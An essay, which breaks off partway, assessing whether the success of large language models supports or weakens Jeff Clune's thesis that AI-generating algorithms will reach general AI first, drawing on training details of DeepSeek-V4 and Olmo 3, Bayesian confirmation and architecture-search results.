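# Whether the success of large language models vindicates or undercuts the AI-generating algorithm thesis

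## The AI-generating algorithm thesis and how language models are made

An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is an algorithm that learns how to produce general artificial intelligence, leaving people to design as little as possible. The computer scientist Jeff Clune introduced the term in 2019 and argued that this approach would probably produce general AI before engineers could build it piece by piece. The strongest AI systems since then have been large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people designed most of the process that produces them. Whether this counts against Clune's argument depends on what he claimed and how language models are made.

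*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) deliberately defines "general AI" only loosely, as AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. Clune worked at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming at the time. According to the *Jeff Clune CV*, Clune is now a professor at the University of British Columbia and has been a co-founder of the start-up Recursive since January 2026.

### The manual path

Clune describes most machine-learning research in 2019 as following a two-phase programme, rarely spelled out by its participants, which he calls the manual path. In Phase One, researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence, and a typical paper introduces or improves one. Clune's table of candidates has nearly sixty entries and is labelled "very partial". It includes attention (a mechanism that lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others), optimizers (the rules by which training adjusts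 a network), external memory and planning algorithms. Phase Two is to fit the right version of every block into one machine.

Clune thought Phase Two was the neglected problem. Blocks interact, so a version that works well with some blocks can fail with others, and when a machine with dozens of opaque parts misbehaves, it is hard to tell which part to fix. The most ambitious combinations Clune could cite joined about six to thirteen blocks. Scientific careers also reward small teams that publish a few papers a year, while Phase Two might need something closer to the Apollo program. Clune still granted that the manual path could succeed first.

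### Learning as much as possible

The alternative starts from a pattern in the field's history. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program sight directly. Then they wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let a network learn the whole job, and the learned systems worked better. Clune expected the components of machine learning itself to follow the same path, and grouped them into three pillars.

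The first pillar is the architecture, meaning how many layers a network has, what kinds of units it uses, and how they connect. In architecture search, a program generates many candidate designs, trains each one at least briefly, and keeps the best. *Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021) recounts how Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used such a search in 2018 to produce an image-recognition network that beat the best human designs of the time.

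Next comes the learning algorithm, the procedure by which a system gets better at a task. Research on learning this procedure is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Teams at DeepMind and OpenAI independently trained recurrent networks, which carry their internal activity forward from one moment to the next, on families of related tasks. They then froze each network's weights (the adjustable numbers that store what it learned in training) and gave it a new task from the same family. The networks still improved with practice. Since the weights could no longer change, the learning had to be happening in the networks' activity, so training had produced a learning algorithm that nobody wrote.

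The third pillar is the training environment, meaning the tasks and data a learner practises on and the order in which it meets them. Clune considered this the hardest of the three and the least studied. One of Clune's own examples is the generative teaching network, a network whose job is to make training data for a second, "student" network. The researchers score the teacher by how well the student then does on a real test, in this case reading handwritten digits, and adjust the teacher accordingly. The images it ended up generating looked like no digit a person would recognise. The student learned to read real digits from them anyway, four times faster than from real examples. (POET, a program from the same circle of researchers that generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, is the better-known attempt.)

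Clune expected researchers to supply an AI-GA with some starting materials, such as the kinds of artificial neuron available. He conjectured that they would need to find fewer of these than the building blocks the manual path requires.

### Outer and inner loops

All three pillars share a two-level structure. A slow outer loop searches for better learners, and each learner then does its own, much faster learning in an inner loop.

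Clune relies on the example of evolution. In its outer loop, animals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the genes that build brains change a little each generation. The inner loop is what one animal learns during its life. The outer loop is very wasteful, but it produced human brains, which can learn a new skill from a handful of examples. Clune uses the same point to answer the complaint that AI-GAs would need absurd amounts of data. The search for a good learner would need that much data, but the resulting learner should need only a few labelled cases when faced with, say, a new disease.

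Clune also uses evolution as an existence proof. Clune calls the learn-as-much-as-possible approach the only one "that we are certain can work", because a very simple, unintelligent algorithm, in the right conditions, went from the first replicators to the human mind. There is no such proof for assembling a mind from parts. Clune acknowledges that evolution had a whole planet to run on, and leaves open whether researchers can extract what made it work and run it on the computers they will have. The argument doesn't require imitating evolution. Clune objects to the label "evolutionary approach" because the outer loop could use other methods, including the gradient-based training described below.

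### The making of a language model

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they build them. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not disclose their parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The fullest accounts come from developers who release their models openly, and two are especially detailed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the technical report on a leading open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose engineers estimate that it is three to six months behind the best closed models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a smaller model from the Allen Institute for AI, down to the individual training documents.

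People choose the architecture. Both models are Transformers, a network design from 2017 that relies on attention. DeepSeek's engineers chose 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters (mostly weights) for the larger version of V4, and grouped the parameters into "experts" so that only 49 billion are active for any one piece of text. They also redesigned the attention mechanism to handle very long documents.

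Language models are trained mostly on text that people wrote. Olmo 3's main training mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Web pages make up 76% of it and academic documents about 14%, and most of the rest is computer code and mathematical pages. Encyclopedias account for 0.04%. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, describes a broadly similar mix, with more than 10 trillion tokens of text from public web collections, OpenAI's own crawler, partners and users. It also lists synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models and tasks that experienced professionals helped to create.

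People and programs share the decisions about training data. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and cut them to 9.7 billion by applying rules for spam, language and length and then removing duplicates. To set the proportions of the mix, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicts test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted result. An algorithm set the percentages, but people chose the candidate sources, the tests that defined "best" and a limit on how often any source could repeat.

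**Pretraining.** This is the long first stage, in which the network learns to predict the next token of that body of text. For each position in a document, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in DeepSeek's case. Training then looks at the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Over a stretch of $T$ tokens the error, or loss, is

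$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. A network that gave the right token a probability of one half incurs a loss of about 0.7 there; at one in a hundred the loss is 4.6.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing how it would change if each weight grew slightly, then moving all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. DeepSeek's larger model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, or at least about 350,000 steps. People chose the objective, the optimizer (a more elaborate version of the rule above) and the learning rate schedule. They also intervened when the run became unstable, using fixes they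 say they do not fully understand. Gradient descent set the values of all 1.6 trillion weights.

Pretraining produces a base model. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, compares how a base model and its finished version respond to someone who feels overwhelmed at work and asks what to do. The base model treats the message as text to continue, because nothing in its training marked the message as one side of a conversation.

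**Post-training.** The later training that turns a base model into a useful one goes by this name, and it usually mixes three methods.

The simplest method is training on examples. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and run the same next-token training on them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused an Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for this stage, about 302,000 of them from one collection of chat conversations. People decide what goes in the set, although another model may well have written the responses.

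Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, one judged better than the other, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The Olmo 3 recipe includes about 150,000 such pairs. People can judge which response is better themselves or set up a procedure to do it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics or code, the scorer can be a simple program that compares the answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. People choose the problems and write the check, but the model finds its own way to the answer. OpenAI says it trains its reasoning models to reason this way. Essays and advice have no answer key, so DeepSeek's engineers write grading rubrics and have the model do the grading, training it to grade well and to answer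 at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this takes only a small amount of human annotation. The engineers also trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other areas, then trained one model to match the outputs of more than ten of them, giving each specialist a weight that typically reflects its importance.

Developers also order these stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through post-training. Olmo 2 was trained on examples, then on preferences, then with reinforcement learning. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preferences, and one experimental version of Olmo 3 skipped the examples. Theory offers little guidance, so Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times with different settings and kept what tested best. Their larger model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 processors, including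 47 days for pretraining and its extensions, and they estimate that this cost $2.75 million.

**Agents.** The newest models do much of their work inside an agent, a program that gives the model a goal, carries out the actions it writes (such as searching the web or running code), returns the results and repeats. Engineers write this program and choose its tools, while the model's output determines each next step. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout. Developers also use agents in training. DeepSeek, for example, built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated practice computers at once for post-training and testing.

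Clune's thesis was a bet on learned pipelines, in which algorithms would find the architecture, the learning rule and the training tasks. It was also, in Clune's words, "a bet on learning in simulated worlds". For the leading systems of 2026, people chose the architecture, the learning rule and most of the training stages, and the first and longest stage was training on trillions of words of human writing. Clune has since added a fourth pillar, pretraining on human data. Yet gradient descent found every weight in these systems, and nobody programmed the resulting abilities by hand.

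## What the thesis predicted and what would count against it

Language models can count for or against Clune only on what he claimed, and his claims in 2019 varied a great deal in strength. He claimed that an AI-GA can work, that learned solutions replace hand-designed ones, that an AI-GA will probably reach general AI first, and that researchers should move effort and money towards the idea. A reader could accept one of these claims without accepting the next.

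### Four separate claims

The feasibility claim is the most secure, because its main support is that evolution already produced people. Clune wrote that the three pillars, "if we could get them to work well, should produce general AI". It is unclear how much computation that would take. In 2019 nobody had tried to combine the pillars, and he acknowledged that the third alone might need orders of magnitude more computation than anyone had. He predicted that researchers would work out what role environments played in evolution and save most of the computation by reproducing only that role. Decades of open-ended searches that stall, however much computing power they get, would count against the feasibility claim. The success of a different method wouldn't, so language models have little bearing on it.

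The trend claim is easier to refute. Clune believed that learned pipelines would go on replacing hand-designed ones, and that the trend would increasingly apply "to the machinery of machine learning itself". The first half of this claim concerns what a system knows, such as how to spot an edge in a photograph, and the second concerns the architecture, the learning algorithm, and settings such as the learning rate. By 2019 the first half had decades of history behind it. For the second half he could point to some record-setting image networks found by architecture search, a growing use of automatic tuning, and recent results in meta-learning. He was most definite about architectures, where he thought it reasonable to assume that search would replace hand design "in the years and decades to come". If the best systems keep hand-designed architectures and learning rules even when computing power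 is plentiful, that would count against only the second half of the claim.

The word "learned" was already ambiguous in 2019. Clune cites BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, both as an example of attention mechanisms, the kind of building block that researchers on the manual path devise, and as an example of learning displacing hand-made methods in language understanding. Both citations are fair, because Google's researchers chose a Transformer for BERT, which then learned what it knew about language from text. Clune clearly counts the architecture itself as manual work, since he names transformers among the parts that manual researchers build and that an AI-GA should learn for itself.

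People who ask whether language models have refuted Clune usually mean his claim that the AI-GA path was more likely to produce general AI first. But he expressed "high uncertainty" about this and thought either path could win, and in the abstract he calls the two "roughly equally promising". He gave four main reasons for leaning towards AI-GAs: they can use as much computing power as becomes available, learned systems have often overtaken hand-made ones, a small team can start right away on an algorithm that might yield general AI, and the AI-GA path skips Phase Two, the assembly of all the parts.

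Clune's point about computing power relied on Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Earlier that year, in *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) had argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation eventually win by a large margin. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people now cite the essay to justify ever larger language models. Sutton agreed that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, at least up to the limits of the Internet. Using massive computation therefore no longer sets AI-GAs apart from their main rival, which weakens this support for the race claim. Clune had also named a shortage of computing power as the chief threat to his forecast, because the manual path needs less of it. He wrote that his confidence in AI-GAs would have risen greatly if vastly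 more had arrived overnight.

The call to shift investment depends least on which path is ahead. Clune argued that a field almost wholly committed to the manual path should put substantial resources into the alternative, and that even a 1% to 5% chance of AI-GAs winning would justify a corresponding share. He also thought the work would be worthwhile if AI-GAs lost, because it might explain how a simple process can produce intelligence. If the success of language models leads someone to halve their odds that AI-GAs will win, they can still accept these arguments. Better objections would be that the area is no longer neglected, or that its dangers outweigh its benefits, a concern Clune discussed in a section of its own.

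### The passages that limit or extend the claims

Clune qualified the race claim shortly after making it. He expected that the manual path would probably build the stronger systems "in the near to middle term", and that society would get more use out of them. He explained this near-term concession by comparison with HOG and SIFT, two sets of hand-made vision features that learned systems surpassed after 2012. He expected fully learned systems to overtake the manual path in the same way.

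The hand-made approach stayed ahead for about seven years after HOG was published in 2005. Clune's paper also came out about seven years before the language models of 2026. The coincidence proves nothing, but a lead of this length is ordinary by the standard of his own example.

Clune also conceded that the fastest way to a decent solution is probably to build in a lot of human knowledge, while relying on learning tends to work better for more ambitious, longer-term goals. This fits the rise of language models rather well. Sutton similarly argued in his essay that human knowledge always helps at first, but that the gains then plateau.

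Computer chess shows how long the first stage can last. Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, points out that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on expert knowledge as well as brute force. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second and judged them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis. About two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses, and says it is only a guess, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. If he is right, anyone who tested the method then would have thought it a failure, though it eventually proved better.

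The concession allows for a manual lead, but the unification clause goes further and allows for a manual win. Clune considers the possibility that the manual path needs only a few building blocks rather than hundreds. Physics has precedents, since theorists have several times replaced a complicated set of ideas with a smaller and simpler framework. If the same happened in AI, and "everything is being learned from a few basic principles", he thought the result would look more like an AI-GA than like manual engineering. He describes the AI-GA approach as itself the search for a set of simple building blocks, so "true unification would validate it".

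An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) must start from few hand-made parts and learn everything else. On a strict reading, a short recipe does not qualify if people still pick the architecture, the learning rule and the tasks. On a looser reading, the recipe only has to be short, since every AI-GA starts from some parts that people supply, as Clune himself says. Whether the recipe for a language model is short depends on how one counts its hand-made parts.

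Clune's remarks on human data are mixed. He calls AI-GAs "a bet on learning in simulated worlds" and hypothesizes that general AI could arise entirely inside virtual worlds and, being general, would then learn quickly in ours, for instance by controlling a robot. Yet in the same discussion he suggests giving the environment generator access to the Internet, so that it could learn to set tasks such as classifying real photographs, imitating people in online videos or solving problems from textbooks. He thinks this might also make the resulting AI better at solving problems in our world and communicating with us.

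So Clune never ruled out human data. But he described a learned generator that turns the Internet into tasks, whereas the developers of language models skipped the generator and trained directly on the text. Rohin Shah had already questioned the simulated half of the plan in his review of the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. Shah suspected that the complexity of the real world had been crucial to evolution's success and that simulations would struggle to match it. He thought Neural MMO, a research environment modelled on online games with many players, was nowhere near complex enough. Pretraining on human text avoids that difficulty because it uses people's extensive descriptions of the world instead of a simulation. Clune later treated such pretraining as a shortcut for AI-GAs, but whether that reply succeeds is a separate question from what he wrote in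 2019.

Clune says that no amount of computing power spent on training a computer to recognise images, play Go or generate text will suddenly make it sentient. The usefulness of today's chatbots doesn't refute this, because the claim is about sentience suddenly emerging, not about how useful text generators would become. He makes it while discussing safety, to contrast ordinary training with AI-GA experiments. He worries that a scientist might start one, go to sleep, and wake to find that it has created sentient life.

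However, he introduces the remark with "As mentioned above", and the closest match earlier in the paper is about ability. There he argues that no amount of self-play at virtual soccer, Go or the video game Dota will yield an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science, because the surrounding world never changes. Text generation is not on that earlier list. A critic could still say that Clune lumped it in with narrow tasks, and that criticism has some merit, but it concerns his emphasis.

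### The two arguments in premises

The case that language models undercut the thesis goes like this:

1. Clune expected learned pipelines to beat hand-designed ones, and he bet on simulated worlds.
2. People designed the pipeline that produces language models, and its main raw material is human writing.
3. Language models are the strongest AI systems of 2026.
4. A lead for such systems is less likely if Clune was right than if he was wrong.
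5. So the thesis has lost support.

Nobody seriously disputes the third premise. Sutton supports the second. He told Patel that language models are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. The language researcher Anna Rogers (2026) goes further in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post for ICLR Blogposts. Rogers separates a hard reading of Sutton's lesson (scale is all you need) from a soft one (methods that rely on human knowledge lose to methods that rely on computation), and argues that language models are a poor example even of the soft one, because a chess program can generate its own games but people had to write every good text. Developers now choose training data to raise scores on particular tests, which Rogers likens to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns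 by hand, except that engineers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. On this view, scaling has made language processing more dependent on handcrafted knowledge.

This seems right about the data, but Clune complained about researchers having to discover and assemble the mechanisms of intelligence, and people who write web pages do neither. The reliance on human text counts heavily against the bet on simulated worlds, but much less against the claim that learned mechanisms work better than designed ones.

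The opposite argument starts from a different idea of what the thesis was:

1. The core of Clune's thesis is that learning and computing power replace hand design.
2. Language models did this to language processing, where researchers used to write rules and features by hand.
3. Language models also learn new tasks from examples in their prompts, and nobody designed the procedure by which they do it.
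4. These developments are more likely if Clune was right than if he was wrong.
5. So the thesis has gained support.

The second premise has a long history. Rogers recalls the researcher Frederick Jelinek's quip that his speech recogniser got better every time he fired a linguist. Nielsen quotes an early version of the third premise from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who describes OpenAI as betting that simple training algorithms, on top of large and simple architectures such as Transformers, would "meta-learn their way to powerful capabilities". That is close to a forecast of what happened, and it sounds much like Clune's second pillar.

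The trouble is in the first premise. Half of the trend claim, the belief that learning and computing power beat hand-coded knowledge, was one Clune shared with Sutton and many others, so they all share the credit for its success. Clune differed in extending the claim to the machinery of machine learning itself. In 2019 he had already listed language understanding and translation among the fields that had switched to learning, and used them as grounds for the thesis, so counting their switch as a successful prediction would use the same evidence twice. The generality that the same approach has reached since then is new and deserves some credit. How much learning from prompts counts depends on whether it is the kind of meta-learning he had in mind.

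Language models could raise the probability that learning beats hand-coded knowledge while lowering the probability that an AI-GA reaches general AI first. Much of the disagreement comes from people using one name for both claims.

### Support as a change in probability

Weighing the fourth premise in either argument requires definitions of "vindicate" and "undercut". Patrick Maher explains in *Confirmation Theory* that, according to many philosophers of science, evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. In that sense, evidence vindicates a claim if it makes the claim more probable and undercuts it if it makes the claim less probable. Evidence can therefore vindicate a claim without proving it, or undercut a claim that is still more likely true than false.

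Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

How strongly evidence supports or counts against a hypothesis depends on $P(E\mid H)$, the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and $P(E\mid \text{not }H)$, the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* likewise says that we should judge hypotheses by how likely they make the evidence.

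Here is an example with invented numbers, purely as an illustration. Let $H$ be the race claim, and give it a prior probability of 60%, which seems a fair match for "more likely" held with "high uncertainty". Let $E$ be the fact that hand-designed systems lead in 2026. If the manual path is going to win the race, its systems ought to be ahead by now, so give $E$ a chance of 80% in that case. If the AI-GA path is going to win, a manual lead in 2026 is less to be expected; say 40%. Then

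$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{0.4\times 0.6+0.8\times 0.4}=\frac{0.24}{0.56}\approx 43\%$$

The race claim has gone from probable to slightly improbable, which is a real loss and a long way from a refutation.

Now take the near-term concession seriously. Clune said in advance that the manual path would probably lead for a while, so a manual lead is roughly what a believer in the race claim should expect to see. Raise the 40% to 70% and leave everything else alone:

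$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{0.7\times 0.6}{0.7\times 0.6+0.8\times 0.4}=\frac{0.42}{0.74}\approx 57\%$$

The same fact now changes the claim's probability by about three percentage points. At 80%, the evidence would be equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the probability would not change. A defender who wants the lead of language models to count in Clune's favour needs a probability above 80% or a different description of the evidence. Defenders usually choose a different description. If language models are learned systems, the evidence is that learned systems lead, which a believer in AI-GAs has strong reason to expect.

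Clune's defenders and critics can agree on every fact about language models and still disagree about that one number, which the 2019 paper doesn't specify. The vision precedent supports a high value, since hand-made features led until learned features overtook them. The progress of the leading systems supports a lower one. The concession that the manual path will be ahead allows for a long lead when general AI is far away, because there is plenty of time for another approach to catch up. It allows for less with each step the leading systems take towards general AI, because the other approach has to overtake the manual path before it gets there. How close the leading systems are depends on what one means by general AI.

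### When a concession protects too much

The concession has no date, since Clune speaks of the "near to middle term" and of learned systems winning "eventually". Nielsen makes the same complaint about Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, asking whether that means in five years, twenty or a hundred. Such a claim doesn't help researchers decide what to work on in the next decade. If a lead for the manual approach in 2026, 2036 or 2046 would be equally compatible with the thesis, then a current lead is never evidence against it, and the 40% in the example gradually rises to 80% and stays there.

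In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper held that a scientist may add an auxiliary hypothesis to a theory only if the addition makes the theory easier to test; Critical Rationalism's *Stanford Encylopedia Criticisms* (2010) reproduces the passage. Popper wanted to rule out ad hoc rescues, in which somebody meets an awkward result and invents a reason why it doesn't count. Clune's concession is different because he made it in the original paper, before there was an awkward result to explain away. It was also a fairly risky prediction, since he would have been wrong about the near term if AI-GAs had taken the lead by 2022.

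The race claim is false if a hand-built system becomes the first general AI. The concession about the near term only postpones that test. The trend claim has no such endpoint, since someone can always say that learned components will replace hand-designed ones later. It can still be tested by checking whether developers of the best systems now search for architectures, let training discover the learning rule, or have algorithms invent the tasks, and whether these practices are spreading.

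Amendments made after 2019 are more open to Popper's objection. In his course slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune still calls AI-GAs "Likely to be fastest path to AI", but he now proposes starting from giant human datasets to avoid needing a planet-sized computer. This makes the thesis harder to test, because more kinds of system would count as a success for AI-GAs. He can make it more testable with a new prediction, for instance that pretrained systems which also learn their own architectures, learning rules and tasks will outperform pretrained systems that people tune by hand. If nobody will say in advance what such a system would have to do, the amendment is just a way of claiming the leading approach's success for AI-GAs.

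The unification clause needs the same discipline. The concession allows for a manual lead, and the clause counts a manual victory as an AI-GA victory if the winning recipe is simple. Clune also expected hybrids of the two paths and thought it would often be hard to say which path a project was on. Somebody who uses all of these freely can describe almost any outcome as a success for him. The race claim clearly fails only if general AI first arrives from a system with many parts that people had to discover, choose and fit together. Whether language models are heading that way depends on how many such parts they have.

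## How much of a language model is designed by hand

One way to count a language model's hand-made parts is to check its design against Clune's 2019 table of nearly sixty building blocks. *DeepSeek-V4* can be used for this because it describes its model's design down to individual settings. By a rough count, DeepSeek's engineers built in about fifteen of the blocks, and people designed almost all of those.

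### The recipe, part by part

| Component | What DeepSeek-V4 uses | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Two compressed forms, alternating through the layers | People designed both |
| Skip connections | Four parallel streams with constrained mixing | People designed the form; training sets the mixing |
| Normalisation | RMSNorm, with extra uses inside attention | People designed it; it made another fix unnecessary |
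| Activation function | SwiGLU, with limits on its values | A search found one ingredient; people did the rest |
| Optimizer | Muon for most weights, AdamW for the others | People designed both |
| Learning-rate schedule | Short rise, long plateau, final decay | People chose it |
| Data mixture | Web pages, code, mathematics, long documents | People chose the categories; DeepSeek doesn't publish the proportions |
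| Reinforcement learning | GRPO for specialist models, then distillation | People designed both; distillation replaced an earlier stage |

More than forty of Clune's entries are missing from V4. It has no capsules, no Hebbian learning (a rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together), and no hand-written module for planning, causal reasoning or theory of mind. Today's models can still do a good deal of planning and causal reasoning, because they learned to in training. This partly supports Clune, who thought an AI-GA should learn such abilities. But he also thought that Phase Two might involve dozens or hundreds of parts, and language models have gained many abilities with far fewer.

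His warning that parts interact has held up better. While training V4, the engineers saw sudden jumps in the loss, and returning to an earlier saved state only postponed the next one. Working by hand, without an outer loop, they traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make worse. They responded by assigning tokens using a slightly older copy of the weights whenever a jump occurred, and by limiting the values that the activation function could produce.

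### Where design stops and training starts

Training can determine part of a component that people designed. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. V4 replaces it with two mechanisms. One merges every 4 earlier tokens into a single entry and uses only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other merges every 128 tokens and uses all the resulting entries. People chose these three numbers, while training determines how to merge the tokens and which entries are relevant.

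Skip connections let information bypass a layer. A standard Transformer adds each layer's output to its input, or $x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l(x_l)$. V4 carries four parallel streams, $X_l$, and mixes them at every layer:

$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,F_l(A_lX_l)$$

The engineers wrote this equation and required the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and each of its rows and columns to sum to one, so that the mixing cannot amplify the signal from layer to layer. Training then sets the values in $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$, which vary with the text, so wiring that used to be fixed is now adjustable.

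The Chinese company Moonshot AI made a similar change in Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3's layers use attention scores to weigh the contributions of earlier layers. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, this improves results slightly but consistently and adds about 4% to the cost of training.

These are small steps in the direction that Clune predicted, with gradient descent taking over decisions that designers used to make. Not every change goes that way, since in V4's first three layers a fixed formula assigns each token to its experts based only on which token it is.

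Some parts turned out to be unnecessary. RMSNorm, a rescaling step that keeps numbers at a common size, already stops attention scores from exploding, so DeepSeek's engineers dropped a separate fix for that problem. K3 has no positional embeddings, which normally tell a Transformer where each token is in the text. GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't need the separate value function that Clune lists. For V4, DeepSeek's engineers replaced their previous model's whole mixed reinforcement-learning stage with distillation from the specialists.

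The learning-rate schedule is the clearest case of human choice. For the larger V4 model, the rate rises for 2,000 steps, stays at 0.0002 for most of the run and then falls to a tenth of that. Researchers with smaller models can automate a little of this. *MuonGS* (2026), a study of a new optimizer, fixed the shape of the schedule by hand and searched only over a grid of values for the rate itself.

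### Swish and Lion

Automated searches did produce two well-known components. The activation function is the simple non-linear rule that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, had a program assemble candidates from elementary functions and test them in small image networks. The best was Swish:

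$$f(x)=x\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta x}}$$

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had proposed the version of Swish with $\beta=1$ by hand a year earlier, so the search partly rediscovered a human idea. Noam Shazeer, also at Google, then created SwiGLU by combining Swish with a gate, a second signal that multiplies the first.

V4 uses SwiGLU, which is built on Swish, the one clear contribution of automated search among the eight components. But DeepSeek's engineers recommend replacing SwiGLU with a function that needs no exponentials or divisions, because those operations slow the chips down. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, reports that K3 has already switched to a function called SiTU.

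Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google found the optimizer Lion through an evolutionary search over short programs, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). They started the search from AdamW, the human-designed standard, and simplified the winning program by hand. For each weight, AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. Lion keeps only the first and uses just its sign, so every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. MosaicML trained the language model MPT-7B with Lion in 2023.

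For most of V4's weights, though, DeepSeek's engineers replaced AdamW with Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators had published in a 2024 blog post. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at a time. It evens out the strength of the averaged gradient matrix in different directions, so that a few directions don't dominate the step. *LoopTitan* (2026) reports that every model trained with both optimizers reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW. That comparison doesn't include Lion, so it can't settle whether Muon is better than Lion. It does show that people were still finding substantial improvements by hand after the search had produced its best candidate.

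### Searching for a better Transformer

Researchers tried to extend architecture search from images to language almost as soon as the Transformer became dominant. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) described each candidate network as a list of settings, such as the type of each layer and what it connects to, which allowed about $7\times10^{115}$ designs. The search program kept a population of 100 designs. It repeatedly drew 30 at random, copied the best, changed each setting in the copy with a probability of 2.5%, trained the result on English–German translation and discarded the worst of another 30.

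Training one Transformer to its peak on this task took 10 hours on one of Google's TPU chips, and the researchers couldn't find a smaller task that predicted the full result well enough. So the program trained every candidate briefly and kept training only those that beat the population's average. With 200 chips, it could examine 6,000 candidates using the same computation as 1,486 full trainings.

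The winner matched a large Transformer with half the arithmetic operations, but the researchers had put the Transformer into the starting population. Searches that started from the Transformer reached a perplexity of 4.50, while control searches that started from random designs reached only 5.23. Perplexity is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$, so lower is better. Evolution improved on the human design, but within that budget it didn't reach the same quality without starting from it.

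Two years later, *Primer* (So, Mańke et al., 2021) gave the search more freedom. Candidates were now small programs built from operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, so even attention had to be spelled out. Each candidate could train for the equivalent of 24 hours on one chip and was scored by the perplexity it reached, so a slower design could win if it learned enough per step. Early stopping cut the average training time to about 1.1 hours. The search covered roughly 25,000 candidates and again started from the Transformer, which was necessary because 78% of random programs of the same length became numerically unstable within five minutes of training.

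Most of the benefit came from two changes. One squares the output of the activation function ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. The other adds a small convolution inside attention, which blends each position with its immediate neighbours. The winning program also contained leftovers from the evolutionary search that made no difference, such as multiplying certain values by −1.12. At 537 million parameters, Primer matched the performance of the original design of T5, an earlier Google model, with 4.2 times less computation.

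That headline number overstates the search's contribution. So and colleagues also tested a Transformer with improvements known by 2021, including SwiGLU and RMSNorm. To reach a given perplexity, the original T5 needed 15,700 chip-hours, the improved Transformer 4,600 and Primer 3,800. Most of the reduction therefore came from improvements people had made before Primer, with some help from the earlier search that found Swish. With longer training, Primer's lead over the improved Transformer grew to a factor of two, but So and colleagues acknowledge that compute savings at a fixed model size grow simply because the weaker model reaches its performance limit first.

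### Why people kept the job

Cost, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why developers still design architectures by hand. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the Evolved Transformer search at up to $150,000, about a twentieth of what Olmo 3's developers spent on training their larger model. The same paper describes a method that avoids training each candidate from scratch and costs about $1,250 a run. Primer's search took about 27,500 hours on an old generation of chips, less than the 71,800 hours its developers spent on a single larger comparison model. Any leading developer could have afforded many such searches.

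Developers don't have enough compute to search at the scale they care about. A search with 25,000 candidates would use as much compute as 250 full training runs, even if each candidate used only 1% of a run. Small-scale results don't always carry over to larger models. For example, Primer's search led to much wider inner layers, which helped a great deal at 35 million parameters but less in larger models.

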